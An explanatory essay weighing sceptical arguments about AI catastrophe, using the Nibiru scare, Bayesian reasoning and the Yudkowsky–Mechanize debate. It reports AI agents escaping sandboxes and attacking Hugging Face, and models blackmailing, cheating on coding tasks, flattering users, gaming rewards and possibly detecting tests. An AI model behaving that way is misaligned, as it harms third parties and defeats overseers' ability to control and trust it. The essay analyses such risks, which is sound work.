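# Debunking as a skill, and how far to trust scepticism about AI catastrophe

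## What debunkers do, and what is predicted about AI

Debunking means investigating a dramatic claim and showing, with evidence, that it is false or unsupported. Debunkers work on miracle cures, hauntings, doomsday dates and conspiracy theories, which explain events as the result of a group's secret plan. (Philosophers dispute whether "conspiracy theory" should also imply that the explanation is unreasonable.) After some years of this, many debunkers distrust alarming claims (public warnings that something will cause serious harm) before investigating them, and they are usually right to do so.

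Debunkers now also write about artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent machine under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Skeptic, a magazine devoted to debunking, replied with *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. A person who has rightly dismissed a hundred scares will probably want to dismiss this one too. How much their record supports doing so depends on how they came by it and on which prediction about AI they are dismissing.

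### A debunker at work

In the late 2000s many people came to believe that a planet called Nibiru would hit the Earth, or pass disastrously close, in December 2012. David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA, ran a website where the public could ask a scientist questions, and nearly a thousand of the questions were about Nibiru and 2012. *Doomsday 2012, the Planet Nibiru, and Cosmophobia* (Morrison, 2009) collects the most common ones with his answers. The answers follow a method, though Morrison does not set it out.

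He began by tracing the claim to its source. Zecharia Sitchin, a writer of fiction about ancient Mesopotamia, claimed in books from the 1970s onwards to have translated Sumerian documents about a planet that circles the Sun every 3,600 years. Nancy Lieder, a self-declared psychic, then wrote on her website that aliens from another star had warned her the planet was approaching. Believers later attached the story to the end of a cycle in the Mayan calendar, which supplied the date of 21 December 2012. Scholars who read Mesopotamian records contradict Sitchin, and nobody in this chain had observed such a planet. A bad source removes a reason to believe a claim but doesn't make the claim false.

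Morrison also looked for ordinary explanations for the believers' other evidence. Most of the supposed photographs of Nibiru showed a bright spot near the Sun. The spot is lens flare, a reflection inside the camera, recognisable because it always sits exactly opposite the Sun's image and moves when the camera moves. Believers also cited mysterious objects that an infrared satellite had found in 1983. The satellite catalogued 350,000 infrared sources, and a 1984 scientific paper described several as unidentified, which started newspaper rumours of a tenth planet. By 1987 astronomers had identified all of these as distant galaxies except one, which was a wisp of infrared cloud.

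Then he asked what else would have to be true if Nibiru existed. A large planet that swept through the inner solar system every 3,600 years would have disturbed the inner planets' orbits, which show no such disturbance. Thousands of professional and amateur astronomers around the world would already have been able to see a planet due in 2012, and all of them would have had to keep quiet. The claim therefore depended on a conspiracy theory to explain why nobody had reported the planet. Asking this gave him his strongest argument, because it comes close to proving that Nibiru did not exist, while his other answers only weakened the case for it.

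Finally, debunkers looked at the warner's record. Lieder had first announced the catastrophe for May 2003. When nothing happened, the date moved to 2012. Morrison called such recalculation "a standard procedure for doomsdayers" in *2012 and counting*, a version for Skeptic magazine. The recalculation continued after 2012. A 2017 Washington Post report, which the South China Morning Post printed as *Mysterious Planet X will apparently destroy Earth*, lists failed dates in September and October and a third date that was then a few days away.

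Critics of AI warnings use the same steps. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the forecasts of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, by citing Hinton's record. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes Huang as complaining that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong. But Nibiru was an unusually easy case, because anyone with a telescope can look for a planet three years away, while nobody can look at an AI system that does not exist yet.

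### Four predictions about AI

People who talk of "AI doom" usually treat four predictions as one: that AI will become very capable, that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, that this will cause large-scale harm, and that it will end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "AI catastrophe" means the large-scale harm, up to and including extinction or permanent loss of control. A debunker can accept some of these predictions and reject the rest, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

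As late as November 2025 some critics rejected even the prediction of very capable AI. An article that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) describes computers that can do almost anything a person can as a fantasy, and likens belief in them to a conspiracy theory. The comparison is a poor one, because the companies trying to build such machines say so openly. The prediction has also held up well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, one OpenAI engineer writes of superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics, four years after most people first met an AI that could handle language. People still disagree about how much further and faster AI will advance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*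 (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025. The researchers expected AI to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI research itself, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

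Whether AI systems act against their makers' wishes depends partly on what one means by a wish. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, and that they got out because the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Hinton describes the agents in nearly the same way in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), saying that they mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. But he concludes from this that an AI may work out its own subgoals in pursuing the assigned goal, and that one of these could be to get rid of people. The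 two men more or less agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether better engineering will always contain it. Even if LeCun is entirely right, his explanation accounts for how the agents could get out but not for why they then attacked another company, which OpenAI had presumably not wanted.

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that AI systems could launch devastating cyberattacks or design very nasty viruses, according to a Chinese summary by 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. A criminal could use an obedient system to do either, so someone who is confident that AI will always follow instructions has ruled out catastrophe caused by disobedient AI, but not catastrophe caused by human misuse.

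The field is split on the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% in the coming decades, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is also deeply concerned. LeCun says he is not worried about it "at all", and Huang, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, calls such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. The joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* falls somewhere in between. It describes a "real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but does not mention extinction.

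In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. Half the researchers said 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered nearly the same question, had a median of about 50%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models, but these hardly count as a further opinion, since the models learned from what people had already written. None of these numbers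 comes from counting past cases, and Hinton doesn't claim that his does. He told the Guardian, in the interview that 凤凰网 reports, that he gives a figure only to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters to keep the four predictions separate. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to very capable AI, a 50% chance that such systems would then act seriously against their makers' wishes, a 30% chance that this would cause large-scale harm, and a 20% chance that the harm would end in extinction or permanent loss of control. Multiplied together, these give 2.7%. If the same person became certain that AI is very capable and that it defies its makers, the result would more than double, to 6%, so a sceptic could not dismiss the news as irrelevant to extinction. But most of the doubt was about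 the last two steps, and that doubt would remain. Deliberate misuse, which this calculation leaves out, would add to the risk.

### Base rates, priors and Bayes's rule

Sceptics often defend their scepticism with a base rate, the share of past claims of a given kind that turned out to be true. If 5 out of 100 alarming claims came true, the base rate is 5%. The set of past claims used to calculate it is called the reference class, and it can be hard to choose. Hinton's warning could be classed with prophecies of doom or with scientists' warnings about technologies they helped to invent, and those two classes may have very different base rates.

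A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. A base rate is one place to get it. The evidence then counts for as much as its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

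A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Evidence that is 19 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false brings the odds to 1 to 1, an even chance. Evidence that is equally probable either way leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence that is more probable if the claim is false lowers them.

Morrison's answers fit this scheme well. Lens flare appears in photographs of the Sun whether or not Nibiru exists, so the pictures had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a thousand of them were no better evidence than one. Astronomers' failure to find the planet was strong evidence against it. Suppose, generously, that they would overlook an approaching planet one time in a thousand. They are certain to find nothing if there is no planet, so finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1,000. Even someone who had thought Nibiru as likely as not should then have lowered the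 odds to 1 to 1,000.

Bengio has made an argument like the lens-flare one, but against reassuring evidence about AI. 董 reports that he worries companies trying to train bad behaviour out of their systems may in effect be selecting systems that cheat without getting caught. If he is right, an untrustworthy system is nearly as likely as a trustworthy one to behave well in a test, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that a system can be trusted.

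### Discrimination and response bias

Psychologists distinguish two things that a good record can reflect. Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general lean towards accepting or rejecting claims, whatever their truth. Take 100 alarming claims, of which 5 are true, and three people who judge them all:

| | True claims accepted (of 5) | False claims accepted (of 95) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
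|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Checks carefully | 4 | 10 | 89 |
| Accepts everything | 5 | 95 | 5 |

The person who rejects everything has the best score but catches none of the five real dangers. The careful checker gets six fewer claims right but catches four of the dangers. One can measure discrimination by subtracting the share of false claims a person accepts from the share of true claims they accept. For the checker, this is 80% minus about 11%, or about 69 percentage points. It is zero both for the person who rejects everything and for the one who accepts everything. Their scores of 95 and 5 come entirely from response bias and the fact that most of the claims were false.

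A bystander can use Bayes's rule to work out how much each person's verdict should change the chance that a claim is true. The person who rejects everything says no whether or not the claim is true, so that "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a claim that had a 5% chance of being true still has a 5% chance afterwards. When the careful checker says no, the chance falls to about 1%, because only 1 of the 86 claims that the checker rejects is true. When the checker says yes, the chance rises to 29%, because 4 of the 14 claims that the checker accepts are true. Most of the warnings that even a careful checker accepts are therefore false, but the checker can still be well worth listening to.

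Which of the two does better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Believing a false alarm can be harmful. Morrison told the Los Angeles Times, for *Scientists try to calm '2012' hysteria*, that two teenagers had written to him about ending their lives so as not to see the end of the world. The person who rejects everything rejects five warnings of real harms, while the checker rejects one and believes ten false alarms. The checker therefore does better if rejecting a real warning does more than two and a half times as much harm as believing a false alarm.

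A record of a hundred correct dismissals contains only false claims, so it does not show what the person does when a warning is true. Someone who rejects everything would compile the same record without effort. The careful checker in the table, who wrongly accepts about one false claim in nine, would get through a hundred false claims without a mistake less than once in 50,000 tries. A superb checker could manage it, but the dismissals alone cannot distinguish a superb checker from someone who rejects everything. One also has to know whether the person ever accepted an alarming claim that deserved it. Morrison, who dismissed Nibiru, had already shown that he could accept such a claim, at least about objects in space. Astronomers know him best for his part in defining the danger from asteroids that could strike the Earth.

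## The case that AI doom is one more failed apocalypse

For a century, well-informed people have warned that some real technology was about to destroy civilisation, and it hasn't happened. This gives sceptics a better comparison than Nibiru, which people who fear an AI catastrophe can fairly reject because it had no science behind it. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium magazine, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor tells this history and argues that the public wants stories of technological doom so much that many people would now be expecting a catastrophe whether or not one was coming.

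### A century of predicted apocalypses

Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the end of the First World War. Christian millenarian movements expected the world to end, but they expected Christ to end it and a permanent utopia to follow. Hardly anyone feared that the Industrial Revolution would bring about an apocalypse. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and that industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public took almost no notice. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attack from the air. After the Second World War the fears became more specific, and new ones kept appearing.

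| Fear | Spread from | What people expected | What followed, in Landau-Taylor's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern war | 1918 | Bombers and other new weapons would end civilisation | A war that killed about 7% of Europeans |
| Fallout | 1950 | "Cobalt bombs" would make the whole Earth radioactive | Nobody built one, and weather spreads fallout too unevenly |
| Overpopulation | 1968 | Mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Food became more abundant |
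| Depletion and pollution | 1972 | Industry would run out of materials and poison the world | Metals and fuels became more abundant, and rich countries cleaned up |
| Nuclear winter | 1980s | Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and starve billions | No nuclear war, and doubts about the models |
| Global warming | Late 1980s | The planet would become uninhabitable | Predictions of drowned coastal cities missed their dates |
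| AI | 2022 | Machines would exterminate humanity | Not yet known |

These predictions did not all fail in the same way. Overpopulation is the sceptic's best case. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that collapse would come within a decade, and it did not. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right that bombers would devastate cities. Landau-Taylor gives some credit to the people who foresaw this, but points out that the Second World War killed about the same share of Europeans as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Even so, someone who dismissed Baldwin's speech because civilisation always survives would have been badly unprepared for the 1940s.

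Pollution looks more like a real danger that did little harm because people acted on the warning. Landau-Taylor credits the normal operation of industry with solving it, but he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the scrubbers, landfills and other improvements during the 1970s. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war to test the prediction. The indirect evidence he cites is mixed. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the models predicted. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, but it dispersed faster than the models predicted.

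James Lewis gives a shorter list of failed predictions in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls talk of an existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but widespread obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. His third example weakens his case. A pundit warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed seven million people in three years. But the pandemic came within months of the warning, and the World Health Organization put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone at about 15 million.

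The two men also disagree about nuclear weapons, the most important entry on the list. Landau-Taylor thinks a nuclear war might kill a hundred million people and still be one more terrible war from which survivors rebuilt. Lewis thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk, and that later scares followed the pattern of this justified one. If Lewis is right, at least one warning of apocalypse was about a real danger that never struck, so civilisation's survival doesn't by itself show that a warning was a false alarm.

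Fear of AI has a longer history than the table suggests. The Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new technology, tells part of it in *The Original AI Doomer*. In a 1959 speech, Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, recalled the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction from the 1860s that machines would come to dominate people. Wiener admitted that this had not happened but said that things were different now because machines were advancing so fast. Arthur Samuel of IBM answered that a machine has no will and puts out only what people have put in. More than sixty years later, people are again saying that this time is different, and the archive invites readers to conclude that they are wrong again.

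Wiener seems to have been decades too early. But the domination he feared depended on machines becoming far more capable, so the years when they were weak did not test his prediction. He had also warned, in a 1949 draft article for the New York Times, that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to have asked. LeCun and Hinton both describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face in nearly these words. One reader of the archive objected that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard such machines would be to build, and that nobody had come close until now.

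Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has recommended Pessimists Archive for its clippings about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. In his post, which the archive reproduces among its endorsements, he wonders whether statements about human extinction from AI will join them. Because the archive collects alarms about inventions that turned out well, it can show that such alarms are common but not how often they are right. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, looked for a fuller record and didn't find one. *Please, someone make a dataset* proposes recording whether several of the people building each technology thought it dangerous, which would help distinguish warnings like Wiener's and Hinton's from fears like those about bicycles.

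### Why such beliefs spread

Landau-Taylor thinks that the fears that caught on all spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth, for example, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then offer the public a vivid story in which the disaster arrives within ten or twenty years. That timeline depends on looser assumptions, as the more careful authors admit, but activists, journalists and novelists pass the story on without the caveats. When the disaster hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible.

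He traces the public's appetite for such stories to the world wars. Before them, many people had believed that humanity was leaving such slaughter behind. The wars destroyed that belief, and people came to think that humans are bound to destroy themselves with technology, with each new danger suggesting how it will happen.

If he is right, the spread of fear about AI is poor evidence of danger. People would be afraid whether or not the danger was real, so their fear has a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the lens flare in the Nibiru photographs. A loss of interest twenty years from now would be equally poor evidence, because on his account it is to be expected in either case. He also thinks some experts come to believe in an early apocalypse partly for ideological and psychological reasons, though their arguments can still be good.

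Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this. He says near the start that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern. He also accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time and that we must be closer to a real apocalypse than people were in 1918, though he doesn't know whether it is five years away or five hundred. He asks for a complete argument that doesn't gloss over any critical step.

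Landau-Taylor finds such a step in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis which, for simplicity, assumed a path of development that she called relatively unrealistic. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, had to explain that 2027 was only its single most likely year and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Without the convenient assumptions, he argues, what remains is a group of experts with a feeling that it will happen soon. This is a fair criticism of precise dates. It is a weaker criticism of the prediction that AI will become very capable, because by 2026 people could believe that from what AI was already doing in mathematics and software, without relying on Cotra's model. His criticism would still apply to someone who went from very capable AI to extinction within a few years without explaining how.

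### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Other critics compare the belief in powerful AI to a conspiracy theory. The best-known example is Will Douglas Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Heaven sees magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence like that of religious believers among people who believe AGI is coming. He thinks the belief serves the companies that sell AI and does harm, because it draws money and talent away from present problems, distorts people's picture of the real risks of AI and makes them complacent about other global challenges.

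Magical thinking, the search for hidden truths and the longing for transcendence are traits of the believers. The waste and complacency are effects of the belief, and the commercial advantage concerns who gains from it. None of these is part of the claim itself, which is that people can build such a machine. Nibiru's believers may well have longed for hidden truths too, but their claim also required a vast secret, which AGI does not. Heaven's comparison is therefore mainly a reason to discount the enthusiasm of believers, including those who expect AGI to bring paradise.

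Jon Lindsay makes a better complaint about the claim itself in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). (Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.) He observes that some people define AGI as matching human intelligence, others as surpassing it in every area, others as doing economically useful thinking well, and others as a new form of superintelligent life. A believer can switch between these definitions, saying that AGI has arrived by an easy one or is still coming by a hard one. Critics can do the same in reverse. The remedy is to name the ability in question and say what would count as having it.

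Ruby Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, concluding that because the AI apocalypse resembles the old religious ones, the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. If such prophecies have usually been false, the resemblance may justify a lower prior. It can't justify much more, since a warning can express an ancient anxiety and also be correct, as fears of plague sometimes have been.

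### The charge that nobody could prove the prediction wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) allege a much worse problem than movable definitions, which is that no observation could count against a prediction of doom. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They are criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

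Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if companies train a superhuman AI by anything like present methods, it will end up with preferences very different from human ones and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution. Just as nobody looking at early humans could have predicted a taste for ice cream, they say, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has power. As evidence, they list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They say this is just what one would expect of systems with "alien drives".

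Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day but hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that friendliness proves little, because companies train their systems to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

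The comparison only partly works. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people who bake for their colleagues, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman machines. Friendliness that companies train into an AI is weak evidence of good intentions, much as Bengio argued about good behaviour in tests, but it does not make a hidden plot more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares need other reasons for expecting hostile goals.

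They rely mainly on the comparison with evolution, which the essay attacks. Evolution can change an animal's motives only through its genes, which hold very little of what the animal's brain will learn. AI companies use gradient descent, which adjusts every one of the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network to improve its answers. Barnett and colleagues think this makes training more like bringing up a child, who usually does acquire the values that the parents' culture teaches. A commenter on the essay replied that the adjustments all follow from a simple scoring rule, so trainers have much less fine control than the description suggests. Trainers can adjust every number in the network, but nobody knows which numbers to change to produce a given motive. This ability does make training more powerful than breeding, but one would have to examine the systems it produces to find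 out whether it instils the right goals.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that humanity will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can overpower us, when we can survive mistakes, and a time after, when the first mistake is fatal. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will spend a long time in between, much like Microsoft, which can resist a good deal of outside control but could not take over the world. During that stage, they argue, people can notice problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through such fixes, without anyone discovering a general solution.

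### What one can check beforehand

The essay argues that a theory about future systems should also make testable predictions about earlier ones. It does not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post by someone who takes the danger seriously, agrees that such a theory should make these predictions.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commentator who signs as S.K. goes through the essay almost line by line. S.K. says the book does predict something about present systems: they will pursue whatever their training happened to reward, which at best overlaps with what their makers wanted. S.K.'s main example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that learned to flatter its users even though OpenAI's published rules forbade it. S.K. also argues that the absence of plots isn't reassuring, because no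 existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to take over would have no reason to try yet.

The prediction about training has come true, but it was a fairly safe one. Another commenter on the Mechanize essay points out that researchers had seen the same behaviour years before Yudkowsky wrote about it. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned points for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. Anyone who knew this work would have expected language models to exploit flaws in their training too, without expecting them to wipe out humanity.

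Bayes's rule shows how strong such evidence is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI system has a 90% chance of showing seriously unintended behaviour if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and a 60% chance if they are wrong, since ordinary mistakes in training would also produce it. Seeing the behaviour then multiplies the odds on their theory by only 1.5. Not seeing it would divide the odds by four, because its absence has a 10% chance if they are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. So their theory is open to evidence, and a long run of well-behaved systems would count heavily against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite the blackmail and the cheating as evidence for their theory without accepting that the absence of such behaviour would be evidence against it.

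This works only if the absence is real. S.K. thinks the most advanced systems can probably detect when somebody is testing them. If so, a clean record in tests is weaker evidence than a clean record in ordinary use. S.K.'s point about plots also means that no present record is much evidence of what an AI would do if it could win. Researchers can still check whether unintended behaviour becomes rarer or more common as systems improve, and whether a fix made to one system still works in a more capable successor. Barnett and colleagues should expect the fixes to keep working. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 fits both their picture of a middle stage, in which AI escapes control in some circumstances but not others, and the claim that companies do not get what they train for. The essay's view gains support if the companies fix the cause and later, stronger agents stay contained, while the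 book's view gains support if each generation escapes in some new way.

The last step is much harder to check. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse under forty tonnes can load it with ten and measure how far it bends, because engineers know how bending relates to breaking. Nobody knows the corresponding relation for AI, and the two sides dispute whether it changes abruptly at the point where an AI could win. One forum commenter thinks it silly to demand empirical evidence for a danger that, by the argument's own logic, would appear only in very capable systems. That is a good reason not to reject the argument outright, but it also means the evidence can't yet support great confidence in the conclusion. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a more moderate forum post, says the worry about alien drives has force but is less serious than the book makes out. Its main reason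 is that people don't need to build systems with long-term aims that would be safe to pursue to the extreme, particularly at the middling levels of ability where AI could first help with safety research.

### Where the sceptics stand in 2026

LeCun remained firm through the year. In February, at a summit in India, he was asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon and replied, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). In May he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high school students depressed (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). By October, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, he was calling Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded" (Constantin, *‘I think he’s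 completely deluded’*, 2026).

In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, according to 박지은 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, an article for the Korean news site 아이뉴스24. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that present AI replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because AI is itself software and hackers attack software.

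Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that present AI is too weak to take over. LeCun argues that AI improves gradually and in many areas at once, so no future system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate everyone. This is close to the argument from the middle stage in the Mechanize essay, and it has the same weakness. Gradual progress gives people time to find and fix problems, but that time helps only if they can recognise the problems and are willing to stop for them.

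In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of exaggerated claims for AI, tells Cooper not to worry about that. But he also defends Coxon against false attacks on his character, and says that some of Coxon's claims are true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus believes that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Unlike Lewis, who would call the whole subject a panic, Marcus objects to the prediction of extinction, particularly by 2030. He could easily be right about 2030, but that would not settle whether AI could cause extinction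 by 2050.

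## The case that blanket scepticism fails on rare disasters

Marcus took Coxon's claims one at a time. A debunker who has watched hundreds of scares come to nothing may instead reject all such claims without examining each one, because they are nearly always false. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022) that people who do this stop being useful, even though they are still nearly always right. The post is a series of short fables about experts who rely on a rule of thumb.

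### The sceptic and the rock

One of Alexander's fables is about a debunker who begins by investigating telepathy, Bigfoot and claims against vaccines, finds no truth in them, and then insults the people who believe them. After a hundred cases she stops investigating and only insults. During the Covid-19 pandemic she is the first to condemn hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, which turn out not to work. She condemns fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that had done well in early trials, just as fiercely. Alexander accepts that she is right 99.9% of the time, but says she could be replaced by a rock with "YOUR RIDICULOUS-SOUNDING CONTRARIAN IDEA IS WRONG" written on it. He recommends the rock to anyone who falls for strange ideas too easily, but sees no reason to listen to a person who adds nothing to it.

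She has become the person who rejects all hundred claims, though not through dishonesty. She did real work to reach her first hundred verdicts, but she bases her later ones on her memory of how that work turned out. Someone who reads only her verdicts can't tell when this changed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and forecasting, answered each of Alexander's fables in *Rock is Strong*. He doesn't believe the debunker is right 99.9% of the time. Having got fluvoxamine wrong, she would need a thousand verdicts to average 99.9%, which would take about ten years at two columns a week. He doubts that she would reach even 90% on subjects like Covid treatments, because nothing in physics prevents an existing drug from working against a new disease. A rule of rejecting perpetual-motion machines will never be wrong, but many true claims sound ridiculous, so a rule of rejecting whatever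 sounds ridiculous is only as good as the judgement of the person applying it.

This useful correction weakens the debunker's case more than Alexander's. If her near-perfect record comes mostly from claims like telepathy, she can't apply the 99.9% to claims that are merely strange. Neither LeCun nor Hinton thinks the laws of physics rule out an AI catastrophe.

Mowshowitz also thinks Alexander undervalues good debunkers. James Randi, the stage magician who exposed psychics, became famous because he could work out exactly how they did their tricks. Morrison's explanation of the lens flare was similar. Readers could check it themselves, so it was useful even to someone who didn't know how often Morrison was right.

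A former lifeguard's comment on *Rock is Strong* shows that a high percentage of correct verdicts can mean little. Lifeguards look over the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and this one estimated that somebody was drowning on about one look in 100,000. A lifeguard who never looked at the water and assumed everyone was fine would be right 99.999% of the time. At one look every 20 seconds, somebody would drown about every 70 working days.

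### Advisers who never raise an alarm

In the longest fable, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. She appoints experts to watch for faint warning signs, such as a slight change in the colour of the lava. Some honestly try, but the others belong to a cult that secretly consults a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Whenever an honest expert raises an alarm and nothing happens, the queen punishes that expert and promotes the cultists, who were sure there would be no eruption. Her successors do the same. Five hundred years later, a new queen has only cultists to advise her, and they are still reassuring her when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

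A cultist who serves for forty years has a 96% chance of never being wrong. An honest expert who raises a false alarm once in twenty years, on average, has about a 13% chance of avoiding one for that long. Over the whole five centuries, there is a 61% chance that no eruption will expose the cult. A ruler who promotes people for making few mistakes will therefore promote cultists, even if nobody on the island is stupid or lazy.

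The cultists also make the queen too confident. Suppose a listener is already 99.9% sure that some disaster won't happen. Several experts then say they have looked into it and agree, and the listener becomes 99.999% sure. That cuts the odds of disaster by a factor of about 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Two independent experts who each miss only one real disaster in ten could justify that. But experts who apply the same rule as the listener would have said no whether or not a disaster was coming. Their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the listener should have stayed at 99.9%.

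A listener usually can't tell honest experts from cultists. Suppose a whole profession is equally likely to be honest or to have joined the cult, and ten of its members all say no disaster is coming. If one were coming, ten honest experts working independently would almost never all miss it, but ten cultists would certainly all say no. A unanimous "no" therefore has about a 50% chance of occurring before a real disaster. Hearing it only halves the listener's odds of disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000, and asking another ten experts would hardly help.

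Mowshowitz thinks listeners should expect this. Anyone who knows a rule that is right 99.9% of the time should assume that the experts know it too, and shouldn't change their mind much when the experts repeat it. If an expert brought up a danger unprompted in order to deny it, Mowshowitz would take that as a slight reason to worry. He finds rules that are right 90% of the time more troublesome. With those rules, the experts' agreement is some evidence, because it confirms that the listener has put the case in the right category, but it is easy to give it too much weight.

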